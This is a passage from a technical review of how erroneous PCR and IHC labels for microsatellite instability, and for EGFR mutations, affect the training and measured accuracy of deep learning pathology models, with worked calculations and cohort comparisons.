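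The 10% figure does not apply to errors that depend on the tissue, because the experiment changed labels at random. The team also trained models on labels that a software tool had extracted from pathology reports, and these models did about as well as those trained on manual labels. The tool's errors were concentrated in long, detailed reports rather than spread at random. Marini and colleagues take the similar performance as evidence that the number of errors matters more than their nature. But a report's length probably has little to do with how the tissue looks, whereas poor fixation or scattered tumour cells can cause laboratory errors and also be visible on the slide.

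Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on how easy the task is. *mil-benchmarks* (2021) flipped labels for groups of small everyday images. For handwritten digits, performance barely fell until more than 35% of the labels were wrong. For photographs of objects, which were harder to classify, performance fell as soon as errors appeared. In *No negatives needed* (2025), models learned from the percentage of tumour tissue on each slide instead of a yes-or-no label. Random error in those percentages had a moderate effect until it reached 50%, when the correlation between predicted and true percentages on one dataset fell by 41% for one model and 46% for another.

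In *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,399 widely used lymph node slides, corrected wrong labels and removed 49 problem slides. Returning the 49 to the training set usually made little difference, but adding them to the test set significantly lowered measured performance.

Most of those 49 slides were hard to read but not necessarily mislabelled. Twenty-six showed the effects of cancer treatment, 12 were out of focus, and only four had areas of uncertain diagnosis. The lower test scores may therefore reflect real mistakes on the kind of difficult slides a model would also meet in practice.

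### Correcting the training penalty

Loss correction builds the laboratory's error rates into the training penalty. Developers must first estimate those rates, for instance by comparing the training labels with a better reference. In *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning* (2019), 72% of the prostate cancer grades taken from pathology reports matched the study's reference standard.

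The rates go into a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. For a reference with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%, the matrix is:

| True status | Labelled unstable | Labelled stable |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Stable | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The network still produces *p*, its estimate of the probability that the tumour is truly unstable. During training, the software converts *p* into the probability that the laboratory would label the tumour unstable, which is 0.94 × *p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*). It compares this value with the label and adjusts the network as usual. After training, the software skips the conversion and reports *p*.

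The correction makes one wrong label less likely to undo a correct prediction. Suppose an unstable tumour gets a score of 0.99 but is labelled "stable". The ordinary penalty is 4.6, but the correction converts the score to 0.93, which reduces the penalty to 2.7. If 94% of a group of similar-looking unstable tumours are labelled correctly, the best score for the group is now 1 instead of 0.94.

The conversion does not change the order of the scores, so it can improve AUROC only by changing what the network learns, for example by reducing how much it memorizes wrong labels. It also assumes that error rates are the same for all tumours in a class. In the mucus example, the laboratory missed 70% of the unstable tumours, but the matrix uses a miss rate of 6%. The correction would raise their score only from 0.300 to 0.304, so the model would still classify them as stable.

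### Flagging suspect labels

Another remedy uses the model's own predictions to find labels that may be wrong. The developers divide the training cases into, say, ten groups. They train a model on nine groups, use it to predict labels for the tenth, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it and so cannot have memorized its label. The developers then flag cases where the model confidently predicts a different label. Before training the final model, they can review the flagged labels, reverse them or remove the cases. *Ensemble-based label adjudication (EBLA)* used Cleanlab, a software package that flags labels in this way, and reversed every label the package flagged.

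*A deep learning model to triage and predict adenocarcinoma on pancreas cytology* shows that a model's predictions can expose labeling errors. The developers tested their model on 1,805 cases in ten groups and examined the negative-labeled cases that it confidently called cancer. Fourteen of these were cancer and had been mislabeled. This search could not find cases wrongly labeled positive.

Cleaning the training labels can also improve the final model. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* tested a related method on gene-expression data from 1,098 breast cancers. Cleaning significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 48 scenarios with added label errors, and made no significant difference when no errors were added.

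But this approach can add errors when the existing ones are systematic. A model trained on the mucus tumours learns to predict that they are stable, which matches the 70 wrong labels. The method would then flag the 30 correct labels, and reversing those would leave all 100 wrong. It could also flag correct labels on unusual tumours. The tumours that MSIntuit missed had well-formed glands and no typical signs of deficiency, so the method would probably flag their labels whether or not the laboratory was right.

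Removing cases can also make a dataset easier to classify. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) discarded 603 of 10,616 prostate slides because a list released with a competition's winning entry had flagged them. Some of those slides may have been difficult but correctly labelled.

*Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* applied Cleanlab to its training, validation and test labels, using predictions from an initial network, to make the final evaluation more reliable. But changing test labels to match one network's predictions tends to raise the score of any similar network, even if the original labels were right.

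### Training on each repair protein

A dMMR label combines the results for four proteins. In *Deep Learning based Prediction of MSI using MMR Markers in Colorectal Cancer*, Awan, Nimir and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict each protein's result separately. With separate labels, a failed MSH6 stain gives the network one wrong label out of four, whereas it could make a single combined label wrong.

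The study used 72 colorectal cancers from Coventry in England, 16 of which had lost at least one protein. The team aligned each tumour's four IHC slides with its H&E slide so that software could match the same area of tissue on all five. The software divided the tumour into small patches and gave each patch a label for each protein. If the pathologist had reported the protein lost, the software labelled every patch "lost". If the pathologist had reported it intact, the software measured the staining in each patch and labelled weakly stained patches "lost".

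A network with four outputs learned to predict these labels from the H&E patches. A second, simpler classifier used the distribution of the network's predictions across the tumour to predict whether the tumour was unstable. The method uses IHC slides only for training, so it can classify a new patient's tumour from the H&E slide alone.

| Training labels | AUROC on H&E slides |
|---|---|
| One label per tumour, unstable or stable | 0.815 |
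| Four protein labels per tumour | 0.831 |
| Four protein labels for each patch | 0.922 |

Separating the proteins added little by itself, and most of the gain came from the patch labels. That gain is uncertain because, with only 16 unstable tumours, the results varied widely between the five rounds of testing, and a different version of the second classifier reduced the best AUROC from 0.922 to 0.815. The network also did not generalize to an American cohort, where its protein maps looked similar for unstable and stable tumours.

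Patch labels can introduce their own errors. In an intact but badly fixed tumour, the software would label faintly stained areas "lost", so the network could learn to associate badly preserved tissue with protein loss. Awan and colleagues also took both training and test labels from IHC, so their results cannot show whether the method corrects errors in IHC.

### How shared errors raise measured accuracy

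When a model learns a laboratory's systematic errors, its mistakes match those in any test labels from the same laboratory. Suppose the test set contains another 100 unstable tumours with cells scattered in mucus, and PCR again labels 70 of them stable. A model that wrongly classifies all 100 as stable agrees with 70 labels, so it scores higher than a model that correctly classifies all 100 as unstable, which agrees with only 30.

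The formulas for measured accuracy under conditional independence leave out this overlap. Two covariance terms add it:

- *c*₁ is the share of truly unstable tumours that the model and the reference both call unstable, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. The expected share is the product of their sensitivities.
- *c*₀ is the share of truly stable tumours that both call unstable, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. The expected share is the product of their false positive rates.

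If *p* now stands for prevalence and *L* for the share of all tumours labelled unstable, then:

measured sensitivity = PPV × sensitivity + (1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity) + [*p* × *c*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *c*₀] / *L*

Measured specificity increases by the same bracketed term divided by 1 − *L*. Both covariances are zero when the model's errors are independent of the reference's, and positive when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Positive covariance raises both measures and can push them above the model's true accuracy.

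The extreme case is a model that copies the reference exactly. If the reference has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%, so does the model. Then *c*₁ is 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.0564, and *c*₀ is 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196. At 15% prevalence, *L* is 0.158, and the last term raises measured sensitivity by 15.9 percentage points, from 84.1% to 100%. Measured specificity rises from 97.0% to 100% in the same way.

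| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
| As accurate as the reference, independent errors | 94% | 98% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| As accurate as the reference, half the maximum covariance | 94% | 98% | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| Copy of the reference | 94% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The copy scores higher than the perfect model on both measures, although it gives the wrong answer for 26 of every 1,000 tumours. Partial overlap can also mislead, since at about a third of the maximum covariance the imperfect model already has a higher measured sensitivity than the perfect one.

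A model can make the same errors as a laboratory's DNA test even if it was never trained on that laboratory's results, because a sample with few tumour cells can cause errors in both.

### Evidence from two imaging studies

Observing this effect directly requires a more accurate reference alongside the ordinary one. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used both for 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and 50 from people with normal CT scans. The team scored a commercial AI model against these diagnoses and then against several expert standards, including a majority vote of seven radiologists who had seen only the X-rays.

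| Reference for the model's score | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | 82.6% | 100% |
| Majority vote of radiologists | 94.6% | 85.5% |

The majority vote found only 68.8% of the cancers, but it never called a normal X-ray abnormal, so its PPV was 100%. If its errors had been independent of the model's, the model's measured sensitivity would therefore have stayed at 82.6%. The whole 12-point increase must come from the model and the radiologists finding the same cancers. With independent errors, their findings would have overlapped on about 57 of every 100 cancers, but the reported figures imply an overlap of about 65.

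Huh and colleagues suggest that radiologists and the model both mainly detect clearly visible cancers, partly because experts had chosen the visible cancers in the model's training data. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray at all.

Measured specificity fell because the model found some cancers that the radiologists had missed, and the expert standard counted these as false positives. The model and the radiologists also shared some errors, which limited the drop. If their errors had been independent, specificity would have fallen to about 80% according to the formulas. The same reference standard can therefore overstate one measure of accuracy while understating another.

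The expert standard also understated the benefit of using the model. Ten other radiologists read the X-rays with and without the model. Their sensitivity rose by 6.4 points and their specificity by 3.5 with the model when pathology and CT were the standard. Sensitivity rose by only 2.8 points, and specificity did not improve, when the majority vote was the standard. The study's confidence intervals look too narrow for 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, so the sizes of these differences are less certain than reported.

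In the 2026 crossover study of knee X-rays, AI help appeared to benefit students more when their answers were scored against the original labels than against the independent panel's. Baltay and colleagues had trained their model on labels from the same public collection that supplied the original test labels. The students' gain came mainly from the 23 images that the panel found too ambiguous to classify, so the panel could neither confirm nor reject their original labels. On these images, seeing the model's answer raised students' agreement with the original labels by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on the other 27.

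Leaving out the ambiguous images explains much of the difference. On the 27 clear images, the benefit was not statistically significant under the original labels either (P = 0.087). But when the team kept all 50 images and counted the ambiguous ones as negative, the benefit almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no effect). Counting them as positive still gave a small, non-significant benefit (odds ratio 1.11, P = 0.271).

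The knee study did not find that the model shared the original labels' errors. The model agreed with the original label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel departed from that label, compared with 82% of the other 22. The researchers had selected the images to give the model a fixed number of errors of each kind, so the set could not show which errors the model tends to make. The chest X-ray study is therefore better evidence for shared errors. The knee study does show that the measured benefit of a model can depend on how the reference treats ambiguous cases.

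## Training and testing on labels made by different methods

A model's measured accuracy rises if it makes the same mistakes as the laboratory that labelled its test set. Investigators can remove part of this gain by training the model on labels from one method and testing it on labels from another, but disagreements between the two methods then lower the score. A model that reproduced PCR results perfectly but was tested against immunohistochemistry (IHC) would be marked wrong on every tumour for which the two methods disagreed.

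### Nine cohorts labelled by PCR or IHC

In 2022 Echle and colleagues combined labels from the two methods across nine cohorts and 8,343 patients. A later study from the same consortium, *Fully transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology* (Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues, 2023), lists the labelling method for eight of those nine cohorts.

In the table, "held out" means that the network trained on the other eight cohorts, and "own cohort" means that it trained on some patients from a cohort and was tested on others from the same cohort.

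| Cohort | Label method | Patients | Labelled unstable | AUROC, held out | AUROC, own cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire register | IHC, four proteins | 805 | 14% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| QUASAR trial, UK | IHC, two or four proteins | 1,774 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Netherlands | IHC, two proteins | 2,098 | 11% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Mannheim | Not listed | 35 | 11% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, US | PCR, five markers | 426 | 14% | 0.91 | 0.79 |
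| Southwest Germany | PCR, three markers | 2,039 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Munich | IHC, four proteins | 287 | 11% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Düsseldorf | IHC, two proteins | 196 | 13% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Northern Israel | PCR, five markers | 683 | 16% | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The highest held-out AUROC was in a cohort with IHC labels and the lowest was in one with PCR labels. The five IHC cohorts average 0.91 and the three PCR cohorts average 0.85. Most of that gap comes from the northern Israel cohort, since the other two PCR cohorts average 0.90.

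The cohorts also differed in ways other than label method. The Düsseldorf tumours date from 1990 to 1995, and 91% of the QUASAR patients had stage II disease. The Mannheim patients all had inflammatory bowel disease, and the American set included a few frozen sections. Each centre scanned its own slides. Because each cohort was labelled by only one method, any of these features could explain a difference in results between the PCR and IHC cohorts.

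Prevalence also affects the highest AUROC a model can reach when the labels contain errors. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* reports instability in more than 20% of stage II cancers but less than 5% of more advanced ones. With a reference that has 94% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a perfect model's AUROC would be about 0.95 at 20% prevalence and 0.85 at 5%. The nine cohorts differ much less in their shares of unstable labels, so the maximum AUROC would range from 0.92 to 0.94. It would be highest in northern Israel, which has the largest share. Echle and colleagues mention that cohort's high share of unstable tumours as a possible reason for its poor result, but with these label errors, a higher share would raise the maximum AUROC.

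They also suggest ancestry as an explanation. The Israeli cohort includes many Ashkenazi Jews, who have a specific genetic mechanism in familial colorectal cancer and possibly more tumours with BRAF mutations. Wagner and colleagues' cohort table lists BRAF mutations in about 7% of the Israeli patients, against 5% to 14% elsewhere, which gives little support to the suggestion about BRAF. A check of the scans and file formats found no relevant difference from the other cohorts.

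Random label errors alone could not plausibly explain the Israeli result. If the model's true AUROC there was 0.92, as in the Netherlands, and every negative label was right, about four in ten of the positive labels would have to be wrong to lower the measured AUROC to 0.74. Retesting elsewhere overturned 8% to 13%.

A mismatch between training and test methods does not explain the Israeli cohort's result either. A network trained on that cohort's own PCR labels had a slightly lower AUROC (0.70) than the one trained on the other eight cohorts. Training on a cohort's own data also gave a lower AUROC in six of the other eight. The extra patients from other cohorts evidently helped more than a matching label method.

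The network that scored 0.96 on surgical specimens from the Yorkshire register scored 0.89 on 1,530 biopsies from the same region. Changing the type of specimen therefore lowered the score by 0.07, more than the average gap between the IHC and PCR cohorts.

### What the misclassified slides show

Two pathologists in the study reviewed the slides of all 22 unstable-labelled tumours that scored below 0.25. In 15, they found a plausible reason for the miss, either little or no tumour on the slide or artefacts such as folds, blur and poor preservation. They also reviewed 52 stable-labelled tumours with high scores. They found a reason for the high score in 29, mostly mucinous tumours with few cancer cells on the slide, and none in the other 23.

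Even if mucin explains a model's high score, the tumour's stable label could still be wrong, because PCR can miss instability when tumour cells are scarce in the mucus. But a result from MSIntuit, Owkin's rule-out tool, suggests that mucin often causes errors in the model itself. Saillard and colleagues scanned several slides from each of 200 tumours. Specificity was 15 percentage points higher when they used each tumour's least mucinous slide rather than its most mucinous one, although the labels were the same.

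The Cancer Genome Atlas has other molecular data on the same tumours, which can be used to check the labels. The model scored 16 of its stable-labelled tumours above 0.5. Of the 11 with a known molecular subtype, six belonged to CMS1, an inflamed subtype typical of unstable tumours, compared with 52 of 368 in the whole cohort. Yet only two of the 16 had an exceptionally high number of mutations, about the same proportion as in the whole cohort (73 of 460). Tumours without working mismatch repair should have many mutations, so it is likely that most of these labels were right and that the model gave high scores to stable tumours that look unstable.

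The pathologists reviewed only H&E slides and did not repeat the laboratory tests, so they could not count the reference errors that Echle and colleagues consider possible.

### MSIntuit and differential verification

MSIntuit's developers trained it on PCR labels and tested it on mostly IHC labels. Their 2022 preprint, *Blind validation of MSIntuit, an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, reports an AUROC of 0.97 for 47 Korean patients with PCR labels and 0.86 to 0.88 for the French cohort. The difference can't be attributed to the change from PCR to IHC alone, because the country, laboratories and scanners also changed, and the developers had used the small Korean set to guide their work on the model.

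A label effect should be clearest in tumours on which PCR and IHC tend to disagree. Saillard and colleagues looked at tumours that had lost only PMS2 or only MSH6. MSIntuit flagged 91% of the PMS2 group on both scanners, but 67% of the MSH6 group on one scanner and 72% on the other. On the first scanner it missed two unstable tumours in all. If the percentages and this count cover the same tumours, both missed tumours had lost only PMS2 or only MSH6.

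Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Lynch Syndrome as a Spectrum of Four Distinct Genetic Disorders*, explain why PCR can miss tumours that lack MSH6. MSH6 works with MSH2 to find wrongly paired bases and small loops in the DNA, while MSH2 and MSH3 together find larger insertions and deletions. A tumour without MSH6 still has MSH2 and MSH3, so it accumulates mostly single-letter changes, which do not alter the microsatellite lengths that PCR measures. PCR would have labelled some of these tumours stable in the training data, and MSIntuit may have learned to do the same. These tumours may also simply look less typical under the microscope. The French data include too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

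Adding PCR for only 33 of the 600 French patients is an example of differential verification, in which different patients in one study get different reference tests. According to *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy in the face of multiple reference standards* (2013), this can severely bias measured accuracy. To judge the risk, readers need to know which patients had which test and how accurate the alternative test is.

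The risk is greatest when the choice of reference test depends on the index test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the preferred reference. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. If patients with positive results get a better reference test than those with negative results, sensitivity and specificity are both overestimated. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, other arrangements can cause bias in either direction.

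Patients were selected for PCR because their IHC was unclear or Lynch syndrome was suspected, not because of MSIntuit's output. PCR probably improved the label when the stain was doubtful. But it could also have overruled a correct IHC finding of MSH6 loss, and a model trained on PCR labels might then have made the same error and been scored as correct. The remaining 567 patients had no second test, so any IHC result that was clear but wrong stayed in the data.

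A few labels can change a study's sensitivity figure. On one scanner, MSIntuit detected 81 of 83 unstable tumours, a sensitivity of 98%. If PCR had wrongly labelled three other tumours stable and MSIntuit had also ruled them out, the true sensitivity would be 94% (81 of 86). The figures shifted less between the study's preprint and its published version, which has four fewer unstable tumours on each scanner and reports sensitivities one point higher.

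In the pooled results of Echle and colleagues, patients had different tests depending on their cohort. Most cohorts used one method throughout, so their separate AUROCs don't mix methods, but the total of 22 missed patients combines misses against PCR with misses against IHC.

### Setting a threshold on labels that may be wrong

MSIntuit's calibration allowed it to miss one of 30 slides labelled unstable, so the cut-off falls between the two lowest scores among those slides. Those two scores are the most likely to come from slides wrongly labelled unstable.

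Suppose a model separates unstable from stable tumours perfectly. One false positive label among the 30 does little harm, because the rule allows the model to miss that slide. With two or more, the second-lowest of the 30 scores belongs to a stable tumour, and the cut-off drops into the range of the stable scores. If *k* of the 30 labels are false positives, and those tumours score like other stable ones, the average specificity is about 2/(*k* + 1), or 67% for two wrong labels, 50% for three and 40% for four.

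How often this happens depends on the positive predictive value (PPV) of the laboratory's labels.

| PPV of the labels | Chance of two or more false positives in 30 | Perfect model's average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 12% | 96% |
| 95% | 45% | 81% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% |

In real models, the scores of the two classes overlap, but the loss is similar. For example, a model with a true AUROC of 0.93, whose scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, has a specificity of about 67% at the cut-off that gives 95% sensitivity on correct labels. If one in ten positive labels is wrong, keeping measured sensitivity at 95% lowers the model's specificity to about 41%.

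MSIntuit's specificity of 46% to 47% can be explained without label errors. With the same bell curves and correct labels, a model with MSIntuit's measured AUROC of 0.88 would have a specificity of about 51% at 95% sensitivity and 46% at 96%. Label errors might still have contributed, since they could have lowered the measured AUROC.

The two scanners gave almost identical cut-offs, 0.20045 and 0.20202, which Saillard and colleagues reasonably took as a sign that the scanner made little difference. The similarity does not show whether the labels were correct, because both calibrations used the same 30 patients and a wrong label would have shifted both cut-offs.

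Thirty slides is a small sample even if every label is correct. The developers chose that number after tests on internal datasets, aiming for a sensitivity of 93% to 97%. If the slides are a random sample of a hospital's unstable tumours, the true sensitivity has only about a 40% chance of falling in that range.

In one of several threshold analyses, Echle and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each test cohort to reach 95% sensitivity on that cohort's own labels. Specificity at those cut-offs ranged from 15% in northern Israel to 89% in Yorkshire. False positive labels can lower this specificity sharply. If label errors were independent, a perfect model would have a specificity close to 100% when 95% of positive labels were correct, about 62% when 92% were correct, and 38% when 87% were correct. Modest differences in label accuracy between laboratories could therefore produce much of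 such a spread even if the model performed equally well everywhere. Under the same assumption of independent errors, the Yorkshire result requires at least 94% of the positive labels to be correct.

The researchers also set each cohort's cut-off by averaging the best cut-offs from the other eight. With these cut-offs, the model detected 96% of the tumours labelled unstable overall, but sensitivity ranged from 84% in Düsseldorf to 99% in Yorkshire and QUASAR among the eight larger cohorts. This method avoids tuning the cut-off to the test labels, but the result still depends on how each training cohort's laboratory made its labels.

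### The comparison with standard tests

Saillard and colleagues describe MSIntuit's sensitivity as on par with that of standard tests, which they put at 92% to 95%, but these figures are based on different reference standards. IHC supplied nearly all the labels in the French cohort, so its own sensitivity there would by definition be close to 100%.

If IHC finds 94 of every 100 deficient tumours, MSIntuit's measured sensitivity of 98% means that it flags about 92 of those 94. It could also flag any number of the six that IHC misses, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. Flagged patients then have a standard test. If that test is IHC, it will usually miss the same six tumours, so MSIntuit followed by IHC would find about 92, two fewer than IHC alone. A rule-out tool can reduce laboratory work, but it cannot make the whole process more sensitive than the test that follows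 it.

The comparison also leaves out specificity. MSIntuit reaches its sensitivity by sending more than half of the stable tumours for further testing.

### Swapping the reference

Nádorvári and colleagues at Semmelweis University had both IHC and PCR results for 543 colorectal cancers, and the two methods disagreed unusually often. Their results show how much the choice of reference could change a model's score. If low instability (MSI-L) is counted as negative, a model that reproduced PCR exactly would score perfectly against PCR but lower against IHC, and the reverse would hold for a model that reproduced IHC exactly.

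The PCR copy would flag 65 of the 157 tumours that were deficient by IHC, a sensitivity of 41%, and clear 380 of the 386 that were proficient, a specificity of 98%. The IHC copy would flag 65 of the 71 tumours that were positive by PCR, a sensitivity of 92%, and clear 380 of the 472 that were negative, a specificity of 81%. Since each copy gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.70 for the PCR copy and 0.86 for the IHC copy.

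Both scores result from the same conflicts between IHC and PCR. When IHC is the reference, the 92 tumours positive only on IHC make up 59% of the positive group and sharply lower sensitivity. When PCR is the reference, they make up 19% of a much larger negative group and lower specificity somewhat. A reader who saw only the two sets of results might conclude that the IHC copy was the better model, but the data do not show which test was right.

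The effect is smaller where the tests agree more often. The last two rows use the Chinese hospital series of 855 patients and the series of 502 patients.

| Series | PCR copy against IHC: sensitivity, specificity | IHC copy against PCR: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis | 41%, 98% | 92%, 81% |
| Semmelweis, patchy loss counted as proficient | 53%, 98% | 89%, 88% |
| 855 patients | 81%, 98% | 87%, 96% |
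| 502 patients | 89%, 100% | 100%, 98% |

Even in the series where PCR and IHC agreed most closely, a model that reproduced every PCR result would miss one in nine tumours that IHC labelled deficient. Real models do not reproduce PCR perfectly, because they can learn a test's errors only if the affected tumours look different on the slide. MSIntuit was trained with PCR labels and still flagged 96% to 98% of the French tumours labelled unstable, partly because its developers had set the cut-off with labels from that cohort.

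### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have higher reported scores, which allow for fewer label errors. Liu and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.98 for *Deepath-MSI*. If label errors were independent of the model's scores, the labels' PPV and negative predictive value (NPV) would have to add up to at least 1.96, barring chance variation.

How strict that requirement is depends on how common unstable tumours are in the population. About 15% of colorectal cancers in Western populations are unstable, compared with 7.4% in Chinese populations, according to the paper on *Deepath-MSI*. If the laboratory supplying the labels had 94% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a perfect model's measured AUROC would be 0.94 in the Western populations and 0.89 in the Chinese ones.

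*Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025) used a more uniform test. All 1,376 patients in its five main cohorts had sequencing with a broad gene panel, which avoids switching between IHC and PCR from one hospital to the next, although panels and thresholds can still differ. Another 536 patients came from two public datasets. The model predicts many genetic changes at once and performed as well as, and in part better than, models trained to predict one change each.

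Readers cannot tell from a paper's terminology which method produced its labels. Wagner and colleagues call their prediction target MSI, but five of their ten cohorts have labels from IHC alone.

### Separating label effects from site effects

Wagner and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their ten cohorts and tested it on all the others, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of the training cohort, the test cohort and the labelling method. A difficult test cohort should lower every model's score, and a poor training cohort should lower its model's score on every test cohort. If models also learn patterns specific to one labelling method, they should score higher on cohorts labelled by that method than the other two effects predict.

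Three of the training cohorts have about 2,000 patients each, one with PCR labels and two with IHC labels. The table gives the AUROCs of the three models trained on them, tested on five other cohorts.

| Training cohort | Yorkshire (IHC) | Munich (IHC) | Düsseldorf (IHC) | Cancer Genome Atlas (PCR) | Northern Israel (PCR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Germany (PCR) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
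| Netherlands (IHC) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| QUASAR (IHC) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The PCR-trained model scores below the average of the other two by about 0.02 on the IHC cohorts and 0.01 on the PCR cohorts. The advantage of using the same labelling method for training and testing is therefore about 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance with so few cohorts. The differences between test cohorts are more than ten times as large.

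The AUROC of an earlier network from the consortium fell by 0.21 between the southwest German cohort, which had PCR labels, and QUASAR, which had IHC labels. The newer model of Wagner and colleagues lost only 0.04 between the same two cohorts. The label methods were the same in both comparisons, so here too most of the earlier network's loss must have come from its difficulty with unfamiliar slides.

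The Israeli cohort remains an exception. Every model scored between 0.67 and 0.79 on it, including the model trained on it, which reached 0.88 on the Yorkshire cohort. Random errors in the Israeli labels would produce this pattern, because a model can average them out in training but they still lower its score in testing. The same pattern would appear if the Israeli tumours showed fewer visible signs of instability. Comparing cohorts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

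In a cleaner design, investigators would run both IHC and PCR on every tumour in a cohort, then score one model's predictions against each set of labels. The patients, slides and scanner would be the same, so any difference between the two scores would come from the labels.

Researchers could measure how the choice of label affects training by training two models on the same slides, one with IHC labels and one with PCR labels. They would then test both models on new patients who had had both tests, scoring each model against both sets of labels. If each model did better against its own kind of label, the models would have learned something specific to the test. If one model did better against both, its training labels were probably more useful. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance, and repeating the study at several hospitals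 would show whether the result holds beyond one laboratory.

The study would have to be large, because a model's scores on the two sets of labels can differ only through tumours with conflicting results. A cohort of 500 with a conflict rate of 1.6% has eight such tumours, and a cohort of 2,000 with a rate of 5% has 100. If testing everyone twice costs too much, investigators could run the second test on all patients who were positive on the first and a random sample of those who were negative, then weight the sampled negatives to represent the rest. They would have to choose the sample without looking at the model's predictions to avoid reintroducing the bias that differential verification can cause.

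## Sequencing and rapid PCR as labels for EGFR mutations

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York has come close to the cleaner design, in which every tumour has both tests. It ran a rapid PCR test and a sequencing panel on the same tissue blocks from 1,685 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer. Both tests check for mutations in the EGFR gene. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports how well the two tests agreed and describes EAGLE, a model that predicts EGFR mutations from H&E slides.

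EGFR encodes the epidermal growth factor receptor, a cell-surface protein that triggers growth. Some mutations leave the receptor permanently switched on, and drugs called tyrosine kinase inhibitors can block it. *FACILITATE* (Behnke, Cayre et al., 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found EGFR mutations in about 17% of white and 39% of Asian patients with non-small cell lung cancer, which includes adenocarcinoma.

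An EGFR mutation is a change in DNA, so a DNA test measures the target condition directly, which no mismatch repair test does. But the label "EGFR-mutated" covers many changes. About 90% are small deletions in exon 19 (an exon is a stretch of a gene that carries protein code) or L858R, a change in exon 21 that swaps one amino acid. The rest include insertions in exon 20. Park, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, note that tumours with these insertions resist the older tyrosine kinase inhibitors but can respond to certain antibodies. Two patients with the same positive label may therefore need different drugs.

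### A list of variants or the whole gene

The rapid test is a version of Idylla, the automated PCR system that some laboratories also use to test microsatellites. A technician puts a tissue section into a cartridge, where chemicals, heat and ultrasound release the DNA. PCR then copies EGFR sequences only if they contain one of 51 listed variants. The cartridge also copies an unchanging part of the gene, which shows how much usable DNA the sample held. The run takes about two and a half hours.

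A rapid PCR test gives no signal for a mutation that is not on its list, so it reports the tumour as negative. This can happen even with L858R. L858R usually results from a change in one DNA letter, but a change in two neighbouring letters can have the same effect on the protein, and Campanella and colleagues report that rapid tests miss the two-letter change.

Exon 20 insertions are a larger gap because they vary so much. *Frequency, underdiagnosis, and heterogeneity of epidermal growth factor receptor exon 20 insertion* counts 102 different insertions in a single US database, while Idylla's list has five. The paper projects that PCR tests would miss about half of the patients with these insertions. Since the insertions make up at most 12% of EGFR mutations, missing half of them could by itself turn up to about 6% of positive labels into negative ones.

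The hospital's sequencing panel, MSK-IMPACT, sequences EGFR along with up to 504 other genes. It can therefore detect mutations that nobody has listed in advance, and a molecular pathologist reviews each one. However, it is slower than Idylla, with a median wait of 18 days compared with two.

### What limits sequencing

Sequencing also misses mutations, most often when a sample contains few tumour cells. If each tumour cell has the mutation on one of its two copies of EGFR, a sample with 10% tumour cells has the mutation in 5% of its EGFR copies, which is Idylla's stated detection limit.

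Whether sequencing detects such a small share depends on read depth, the number of times the machine reads a given position. In *Dual pancreatic carcinomas*, which used MSK-IMPACT, average depth ranged from 184 to 1,100 reads per tumour, with a median of 503. If 2% of the copies were mutated, a laboratory would expect about ten mutant reads at a depth of 503 and about four at 184. If it required at least five mutant reads to report a mutation, it would miss the mutation by chance about 3% of the time at the median depth and 69% of the time at the lowest.

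Laboratories need such a threshold because sequencing errors also produce stray mutant reads. *Tumor fraction-guided cell-free DNA profiling in metastatic solid tumor patients* reports thresholds of 2% at positions where cancers often mutate and 5% elsewhere for a version of MSK-IMPACT adapted to blood samples. Sanger sequencing, an older method, needs the mutation to be in 15% to 20% of the DNA, according to *Overview on Therapeutic Options in Uncommon EGFR Mutant Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Two datasets labelled by sequencing can therefore differ in which tumours count as negative.

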